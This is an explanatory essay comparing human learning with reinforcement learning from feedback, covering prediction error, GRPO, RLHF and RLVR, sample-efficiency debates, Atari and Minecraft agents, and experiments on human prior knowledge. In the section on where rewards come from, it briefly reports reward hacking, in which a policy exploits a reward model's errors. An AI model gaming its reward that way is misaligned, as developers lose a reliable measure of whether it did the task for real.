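# Human learning as a model for reinforcement learning from feedback

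## What does it mean to learn from feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go or control robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The name comes from experimental psychology, where reinforcement means an event that follows a response and makes an animal more likely to respond that way again. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike set out this idea in 1911 as the Law of Effect, according to which a satisfying outcome strengthens the tendency to repeat whatever came just before it.

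People also learn from consequences, often from very few of them, though on some tasks they are about as slow as the simplest algorithms. This makes them an obvious comparison for designers of artificial learners. But human learning and reinforcement learning are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich warn that engineers in this field care more about what computes well than about how animals behave, and they cite the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's remark that reinforcement learning has a "tortuous relationship" with theories of conditioning.

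### Evaluation and instruction

Feedback is any information about a learner's behaviour that reaches the learner after it has acted. Some feedback is instruction, which specifies something to do, as when a driving teacher says "brake earlier". Other feedback is evaluation, as when the teacher winces. An evaluation indicates how good the learner's action was, but not what the right action would have been.

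Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluation with a person looking for a phone signal. The caller walks around and watches the signal bars. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to step next, so the caller has to explore. After finding a good spot, the caller can remember it and go straight back next time. Barto and Dietterich consider this combination of search and long-term memory the core of reinforcement learning.

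Exploration involves some bad attempts, and no design removes the need for them entirely. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop at the name because it is recognisable on its own. But an option is better only in comparison with another, so a learner with no other information must try the worse option to find out that it is worse. Trying each option once may not be enough. If one key gives a reward on 60% of presses and another on 30%, a learner that tries each key once, keeps to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on the worse key 35% of the time.

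Instruction is much more useful to a student than evaluation, but teachers still give evaluations, mostly because they are quicker to give. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Riezler, 2019) describes a student of translation whose teacher sometimes writes out a correct version but more often just indicates how good the student's attempt was. Such an evaluation takes only a moment, but it carries very little information. A verdict of right or wrong is at most one bit, while a corrected sentence shows which words to change and what to change them to.

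### Value and prediction error

A learner's policy is the rule, learned or given, that it uses to choose its actions. The value of a situation or an action is the total future reward the learner expects from it. Reward and value can easily differ. For example, a chess move that sacrifices the queen earns no immediate reward but has a high value if it forces checkmate.

The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is the prediction error. If a learner expects V and gets r, the error is r − V, and the simplest learning rule corrects the estimate by a fixed fraction of that error. The fraction, α, is the learning rate:

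V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose a box has several keys, one of which always gives a reward of 1. The learner's estimate for every key starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first reward produces an error of 1, so the estimate for that key rises to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9, which raises the estimate to 0.19, and the third raises it to 0.271. Each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n rewards the estimate is V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It is 0.891 after 21 rewards and first passes 0.9 after 22, when it reaches 0.902, whereas a learner that remembers which key gave the reward needs only one rewarded trial.

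The figure of 22 measures how long the estimate takes to come near the correct value, but good choices can start much sooner. A learner that always presses the key with the highest estimate will repeat the right one after a single reward, because its estimate of 0.1 is already higher than 0. The figure also depends on α, which the designer picks. With α = 1, the rule sets the estimate to the latest reward and behaves exactly like the learner that remembers. However, a higher α makes the estimate vary more when rewards are unreliable. The last column of the table shows how far the estimate typically is from the correct value of 0.7 (its long-run standard deviation) if the key gives a reward on only 70% of presses.

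| Learning rate α | Estimate after 1 reward | Estimate after 10 rewards | Rewards until it passes 0.9 | Typical error if the key pays 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 22 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.46 |

Slow learning is therefore sometimes the right policy. Barto and Dietterich also point out that the principle of reinforcement allows complete learning on a single trial, but that gradual change makes more sense when outcomes depend partly on chance.

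Rewards also arrive late, which raises the problem of credit assignment: working out which earlier act caused a later outcome. One solution is to let the value of the next situation stand in for rewards that have not come yet. The prediction error then becomes r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Imagine a learner that walks through room A into room B and finds a reward of 1 on leaving B, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. After the first walk the value of B is 0.1 and the value of A is still 0, because B was worth nothing yet when the learner entered it. After the second walk B stands at 0.19 and A at 0.01. News of the reward travels backwards one room per walk, so in a long corridor it takes many walks to reach the entrance. (Neuroscientists have found a signal much like this error in the brain's dopamine cells.)

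### Training a policy directly

A system can also adjust its policy without learning values first. In a neural network the policy depends on the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a system in training. Policy-gradient training produces a rollout, scores it, and shifts the weights so that the choices in a high-scoring rollout become more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the whole family of methods from one objective, the average reward J(θ), whose slope is

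∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here τ is a rollout, R(τ) is its total reward, and E is an average over many rollouts. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would most increase it. How the environment responds to each action does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the derivation. The method can therefore improve a policy without a description of the environment.

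The formula has two weaknesses. The same total reward multiplies every act in the rollout, even acts that came after the reward and could not have caused it. And if all rewards are positive, each update makes every act the system tried more likely, including the poor ones, so only the average update over many rollouts points the right way. The usual remedy is to replace the total reward with the advantage, which is how much better an act turned out than the policy's average result from the same situation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for language models, estimates that average result with a second network called the critic.

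A cheaper method compares a system with itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes many rollouts of one task, 64 per question in that work, and each rollout's advantage is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

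According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), dropping the critic roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs, because the critic is typically as large as the policy.

For example, sixteen answers to one maths problem might each get a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no learning signal. Such groups are common. In a small training run in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), 234 of 600 groups (39%) were uniform, so 3,744 of the 9,600 answers contributed nothing.

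*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how many attempts reinforcement learning can take. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of 5.3 million answers. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so the set had about 208,000 questions, and the model attempted each one an average of 26 times. The model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

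GRPO in its basic form does almost no credit assignment. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so one mistake in an otherwise sound proof counts against the sound lines too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version with a separate reward for each step of reasoning, which did better in its tests on a small model but requires a person or another model to judge the steps.

A deeper restriction of learning by evaluation alone is that training can only strengthen what the model happens to produce. When DeepSeek's researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights before and after GRPO, the answer it gave most often was more likely to be correct afterwards, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct did not improve. They concluded that training had mainly made the model favor correct answers it could already produce. This is one result on one fairly small model, so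 it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never add anything new, but it does show how much the outcome can depend on what a learner can already do.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers collect evaluations, for example by showing people two chatbot conversations and asking which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a network that predicts how people would evaluate an output. Finally, they train the policy to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model is needed because nobody can grade millions of rollouts by hand. In an experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues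 that Riezler describes, human ratings of just 800 translations were enough to train one. It could then score any number of new translations, and it raised a translation system's result by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. However, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. For that reason, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The judgements don't always come directly from people, either. DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge the pairs of replies from which R1's helpfulness reward was learned.

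Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, kept the objective of RLHF but gave a fixed reward if the answer was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a rule compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, while code had to pass a set of tests. An equally weighted second reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final result in the required format. DeepSeek chose rules because it had seen reward hacking of learned reward models in large training runs. Rules are harder to exploit, but they work only for tasks whose answers a program can check, and a rule that checks only the final answer fully rewards a lucky guess. Such a rule also makes credit assignment harder, as *ARCA* (2026) notes, because the model receives a single reward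 at the end of a very long chain of reasoning. RLHF and RLVR differ in who or what judges the answers, but in their standard forms both provide evaluation without instruction.

### Models of the world, and learning without new weights

Both methods are also model-free, meaning that the system learns which actions earn reward without learning how the environment works. (The reward model is a model of the judges, not of the environment.) A commuter who has found by trial that the left-hand road is quicker has learned in this way. In model-based learning, the system learns how the environment works and chooses actions by predicting their results. A commuter with a mental map can hear that the bridge is closed and take another road without first sitting in the queue. The AI counterpart of the map is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. A system that practises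 inside a good world model needs fewer real attempts, but this takes more computation, and an inaccurate simulator makes the practice less useful.

Everything described so far changes a system's weights. A trained language model can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. When a user adds a correction or two worked examples to the input, the model can use them in its next answer. A single remark can be enough, but the effect lasts only as long as the remark stays in the input. People also have a small, short-lived store, working memory, alongside slower kinds of learning. An employee who hears once that the boss hates long emails, and writes short ones that afternoon, has done something closer to in-context learning than to GRPO. If the habit lasts a year, in-context learning is no longer a good match.

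### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats it as one definition of intelligence. But people measure experience in several units, and who learns faster depends on the unit.

People look far more efficient than models when learning is measured in attempts. Patel observes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. R1-Zero averaged 26 rollouts per question, which is well below that range but still many more than the student's one or two attempts.

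Ranking learners by time rather than by attempts can reverse the order. At ten minutes per problem, one person would need about a century without sleep to make R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. The machine makes hundreds of attempts at the same time, so the calendar time need not grow with the number of attempts. A system can therefore use practice very inefficiently and still reach the required level first.

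Tokens seem to be a neutral unit for language, but using them to compare people with models still requires deciding what counts as human input. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens' worth of words between birth and adulthood, against tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading language model. Counting all sensory input raises his estimate for a person to tens to hundreds of billions, which shrinks the gap by a factor of roughly a hundred or more. Whether sensory input should count is disputed, and no choice of unit settles the question.

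Efficiency can also be measured by computation. A learner that rehearses old experience or practises in a world model needs fewer real attempts but more processing, so it can look efficient if we count attempts and inefficient if we count computation. The comparison also depends on how many users share the cost of training. Patel points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over billions of sessions, whereas a person's education equips one person, who can work on one project at a time.

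The result also depends on when we start counting the learner's experience. Patel's example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but that teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and being driven around.

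## How much faster do people learn than reinforcement learning systems?

Video games give the cleanest measurements because a person and a program can play the same game, and we can measure both their experience in hours of play.

### Atari and StarCraft

In 2015 the AI laboratory DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games using only the screen and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, compared with two hours for the professional tester who served as the human benchmark.

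In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly ordinary people learn such games. They recruited players online, gave each one an unfamiliar game and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. The players knew which keys to use but had to work out the rest. The researchers compared them with a stronger successor to the 2015 program after 46, 115 and 920 hours (38 days) of practice. The four games were Frostbite and Venture, at which people do better than the fully trained program, and Amidar and Stargunner, at which the program does better.

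People beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, their scores on all four games were higher than the program's after 115 hours, and within 15 minutes they reached the tester's level on every game except Amidar. If "a few minutes" means five, the program had about 1,400 times as much time as people did.

That number slightly overstates people's advantage. The researchers plotted each player's best score so far, which one lucky game can raise and no bad game can lower, while the tester's benchmark was an average over 20 games. The program also had to learn to see, so the researchers call the comparison with its early scores unfair.

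Even among people, learning speed depends on what they know at the start. New players of Frostbite, a game about hopping between ice floes, averaged 356 points in their first attempt. Those who had read the game's manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Players who had done neither needed about five minutes of practice to do as well.

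Reinforcement learning systems practised much more to learn StarCraft II, a strategy game with professional leagues. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the first program to beat a top professional, reports that each agent had up to 200 years of play in 14 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that trained for 44 days and finished above 99.8% of ranked players, but gives no total for its practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates a total of 13,300 years from the published training speeds, or about 1,100 years for each of the twelve agents that trained side by side.

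According to the same post, a person needs well under a year to become competitive, which would make the ratio more than a thousand to one for each agent. But becoming competitive is much easier than beating 99.8% of ranked players, and nobody seems to have measured how many hours people need to reach that level.

AlphaStar needed recorded human games as well as practice. The agents began by imitating those games, and imitation alone put them above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues left out the human games, and the resulting agent had a rating of 149. On the same scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" opponent has a rating of 418.

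### Driving and language

Games are a narrow test. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that people have a large advantage in paid work. He writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended tasks.

Patel also argues that his teenage driver, who needs about 20 hours of practice, keeps a large advantage even if we count the sixteen years before the first lesson. He estimates that the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The mileages in the LessWrong post allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about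 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Tesla's total is about 3,600 times the teenager's, which fits Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. Neither ratio is exact, because companies don't train on every mile they drive and Waymo adds billions of simulated miles. Still, counting from birth instead of from the first lesson shrinks both ratios by a factor of more than 4,000.

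Patel's word counts imply that a leading model takes in at least 50,000 times as much language as a person, and a million times as much if it trained on 200 trillion tokens.

The LessWrong post counts bits instead and gets the opposite result. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. The second eye mostly repeats what the first one sees, so the post adds only 20% for it. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so it receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through its eyes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has had 15 times as much data as the language model.

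Patel also gives an estimate that includes the senses, but it comes to at most hundreds of billions of tokens, well below the model's trillions. Both estimates can be right only if one sensory token holds thousands of bits. Much of this dispute is therefore about how to convert sensory input into tokens, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Counting raw bits has a more serious problem. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, both point out that people blind from birth miss most of the data in the post's calculation and are just as intelligent. If the volume of sensory data explained how people learn so much from so few words, losing most of it should do more damage. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Byrnes also objects that a fair count would have to include the images in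 the models' training data.

Patel's second argument is about learning after a basic education. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, even for models already trained on most of the internet. This comparison avoids the objection about childhood, because both learners start with a broad education. But his evidence is job advertisements and the revenue of firms that sell such data. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since companies might buy that much data because they need it, or because they can afford it and it makes a product slightly better.

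The post's counterexample is that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. That is in-context learning, while Patel is talking about changes to the weights, so both observations can be correct. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) agrees with Patel that AI still needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and expects this to remain true when AI first matches people at AI research.

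### Would a bigger network need less data?

The brain's larger size could explain part of the difference. The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Patel puts the largest language models at about 5 trillion weights, and the LessWrong post uses a rumoured figure of 10 trillion for one of them. Under the crude assumption that a synapse is equivalent to a weight, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the post gives this as one reason people need so little data.

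Patel replies with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's performance depends on its size and its data. It comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the prediction error L of language models to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error that comes from limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The best split is the point at which a 1% increase in N would lower the error exactly as much as a 1% increase in D:

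α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves without changing L. The smaller data set D′ that gives the same error therefore satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the Chinchilla values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the limit on the data saving is a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large network would therefore need more than a tenth of the data. By the same formula, a brain-sized network, with 15 times as many weights, would save a factor of about 4. The precise exponents matter little. If both were 0.35, the limit would be 7.2, and they would have to fall to about 0.1 before unlimited size could save a factor of a thousand.

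The derivation assumes that the original model had the best split between size and data. Developers often train a small model on extra data instead, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has trained on ten times the best amount of data for its size, the formula allows a 29-fold saving, and at a hundred times the best amount, about 140-fold. The derivation also assumes that the fitted curve holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, that the model sees each token once, and that nothing else about the training changes. L measures how well a model predicts text, so the law has no direct bearing on how many rollouts a system needs to learn from rewards.

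Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula supports this if he means that a larger copy of today's models would not learn like a person, but it doesn't show how hard the other curve would be to find. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, for example, proposes training a vastly oversized network at a very high learning rate on a small, varied and heavily filtered data set. If this worked, the Chinchilla constants would not apply.

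Some easier changes already reduce the amount of text a model needs. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. The post also describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a model first practised predicting patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, and then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Nobody has shown that these savings multiply with each other and with the saving from an infinite network. If they did, the total saving would be about 54-fold, while the gap in word counts is at least 50,000-fold.

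### Practice inside a world model

Reinforcement learning has made much more progress on sample efficiency than you would guess from these figures for text, mostly by having the system practise in a simulator it has learned itself.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most efficient of these systems. One of its networks compresses the screen into a list of numbers, the state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Two more produce the policy and the value. Before each move, the agent samples several possible actions, simulates what would follow from each, drops the less promising ones and uses its remaining simulations on the others. The search result determines the move and serves as a training target, so the policy gradually learns to choose directly what the search would have chosen.

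The agent also uses its newest networks to make better estimates of how good each position in its old games was. This lets it learn more from the same play, but it depends on accurate predictions. Early in training, and for its most recent experience, the agent therefore relies on rewards it actually received.

On the standard test, 26 Atari games with 100,000 decisions each, the agent gets about two hours of play per game, which is 460 times less than the 38 days of 2015. The usual scale sets random play at 0 and the human benchmark at 1. EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The mean is not a good guide, since Breakout and Demon Attack contribute over 40% of the total between them. The results vary enormously from game to game:

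| Game | Random play | Human benchmark | EfficientZero V2 | On the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

DeepMind's tester in 2015 also had two hours of practice per game. So on many fast games with frequent rewards, people no longer learn in fewer hours of play than the programs do. They still do in most games where rewards are rare or the player has to explore a large area first. No learning program in the comparison reached 900 points on Private Eye, a detective game in which a person scores nearly 70,000. The failure on Freeway is different, because the first EfficientZero scored 21.8 there with the same amount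 of play. On Frostbite, the volunteers who had read the manual averaged 1,848 points on their first attempt, more than this agent scored after two hours.

The Dreamer systems use a world model to train the policy, rather than to search before each move. The policy practises on short simulated sequences, 15 steps long in Dreamer 3, and learns from the rewards that the world model predicts. A value network estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of easier tasks to learn from first. Finding them is hard because the player has to make a chain of tools first and gets few rewards on the way. Every copy of the agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a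 second.

Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but they already know how to do it, so that figure doesn't measure learning time and isn't comparable to the 58 days.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further and trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. A network first learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next moment of the game from the picture and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then added a policy, which learned to copy the players, and a network that predicted rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the simulated game. When tested in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe, one of the last tools needed, in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. Dreamer 4 was the first program trained only on recordings to find a diamond,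 but it is still far less reliable than an experienced player, who can find one in 20 minutes.

The simulator itself was more impressive. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. It also needed surprisingly little mouse and keyboard data, since it could learn nearly everything else from watching. With that data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions had most of the accuracy of a version that had the data for every hour.

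Byrnes doesn't accept that any of this narrows the gap with people. He cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. He then imagines a later program that needs only 100 real games to learn the rules and plays the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He would find that interesting, but would still regard the 40 million games as an essential fact about how such a program learns.

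Counting simulated play would add a lot to the agent's total. On robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 looks at 32 simulated states before each move. At that rate, two hours of Atari would come with another 64 hours of simulated play, not counting any of the work on old games. Byrnes also points out that mental practice takes up people's time, since someone playing chess in his head notices little of the room around him. A person's waking hours therefore already include imagined practice, while the agent's two hours leave it out. One commenter suggested that people might run fast simulations unconsciously, which would make the human total much larger too, but Byrnes did not find that plausible.

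His objection is right if the question is whether machines learn the way people do. But an engineer whose robot breaks a gripper every few hundred attempts has good reason to count only real attempts.

Waymo and Tesla both already train in learned simulators, so world models don't explain why their systems need more data than people do to learn to drive. The LessWrong post attributes the difference to the car's computer, which can only hold a small network, and a smaller network needs more data to perform as well. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses.

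Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire mileage. He proposes instead giving an existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of wandering around virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. He says no known algorithm would then be able to drive like a person, and that if one could, somebody would already have used this method because it would have been much easier.

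A reply defending the post concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. It nevertheless gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person, given more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer and about two years of varied driving. That estimate is a guess, and even if it is right, much of Byrnes's point still holds, because two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what he allows the learner.

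## How much of the speed comes from what people already know?

Byrnes's driving test gives the machine 18 years of experience before its first lesson, to match the teenager's. Researchers can also do the opposite and limit the person's advantage, by building a game in which much of what an adult knows is useless.

### Hiding the clues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching the spikes or the monster restarts the game, and the only reward comes at the door. The researchers told people only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could.

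The researchers then changed how the game looked, and in one version how the ladders worked, but kept the rewards and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
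| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

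In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But a plain block still stands out from its background, and players treated anything that stood out as worth visiting. Decoys made this habit useless and added more than three minutes to players' time. Making every platform and ladder look different added about as much time, because a player who had learned to climb one ladder could no longer recognise the next.

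With all the clues hidden, people took 11 times as long as in the original game and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the route. If the average time covers only those who finished, it understates how hard the game was.

Even this version left people a lot of useful knowledge. Things still fell down, and the left arrow still moved the character left. With normal pictures, turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post, adds that players also kept their basic vision, sense of direction and expectation that objects persist and events have causes. Dubey and colleagues could hardly finish the game themselves when they combined hidden clues with reversed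 gravity and scrambled keys, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. A standard algorithm did not come close to a solution in 10 million steps, so they used an agent with artificial curiosity, which earns extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to this agent. Only when similar things stopped looking similar did it need more steps, nearly twice as many. The designers of its network had built in a small piece of prior knowledge by applying the same filters to every part of the picture, so the network tends to treat similar patches alike.

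Dubey and colleagues used the agent to check that the altered games were not simply visually harder, but this check is only partial. A cluttered screen may overload a person's eyes and working memory without hindering a network, so some of the elevenfold slowdown may come from clutter rather than lost knowledge.

A rough calculation suggests that visual clues explain only part of the gap between people and the agent. On the agent's smaller game with normal pictures, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When new textures hid what things were, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent was barely affected, so the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding every clue slowed people elevenfold on this game too, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions. Prior knowledge that the masking didn't remove could explain some or all of the remaining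 gap, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of a better way of learning.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. One simple game contained a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Writing the knowledge in

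If prior knowledge makes people fast, a machine with similar knowledge should be fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with a program called EMPA. It uses what they call theory-based reinforcement learning, which is model-based learning where the model is a short list of rules about objects instead of the weights of a network.

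EMPA starts with a language for describing simple games. A description specifies whether each kind of object stays still, drifts at random, flies straight, or chases or avoids something. It also specifies what happens when two kinds of object touch, using 14 possible effects such as "destroy" and "teleport". The player wins or loses when the number of certain objects reaches zero, and the description specifies which objects. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

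The program then works out which description fits what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

Here θ is one possible description, s is everything the program has observed and a is everything it has done. p(θ) is the description's probability before play begins, and p(s | θ, a) is how probable the observations would be if the description were true. Suppose a red block moves one square to the right three times in a row. A projectile flying right would do that with certainty. A block that drifts at random, with five equally likely options at each step, would do it with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, the projectile is now 125 times as likely as the drifting block.

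EMPA starts by giving every description the same probability, so its only prior knowledge about the rules is the range of games it can describe. Picking one description out of 3.6 × 10³⁷ takes only about 125 bits, the answers to 125 yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. A few hundred well-chosen moves can supply that much information.

To find them, the program looks for kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch and plans a way to bring them together. Such a plan can be long, and the program might cross a busy road just to find out what the yellow block does. EMPA plans by using the most probable description as a simulator and searching through possible sequences of moves. Rewards in these games are rare, so it gives imagined positions credit for reaching a goal, for reaching a useful step on the way, such as picking up a key, and for getting closer to either. It also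 discards positions too similar to ones it has already considered.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, and the colours changed from player to player, so players couldn't recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. Someone who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005.

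EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It was ahead on roughly two thirds and behind on a third. DDQN, a successor of DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as the typical person did. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and did not finish the others within a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA learned after a handful of deaths.

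These ratios exaggerate how badly neural networks learn, because people usually finish within 1,000 actions, and a program like DDQN is still moving at random at that point. Tsividis and colleagues say they did not choose DDQN as a serious model of human learning.

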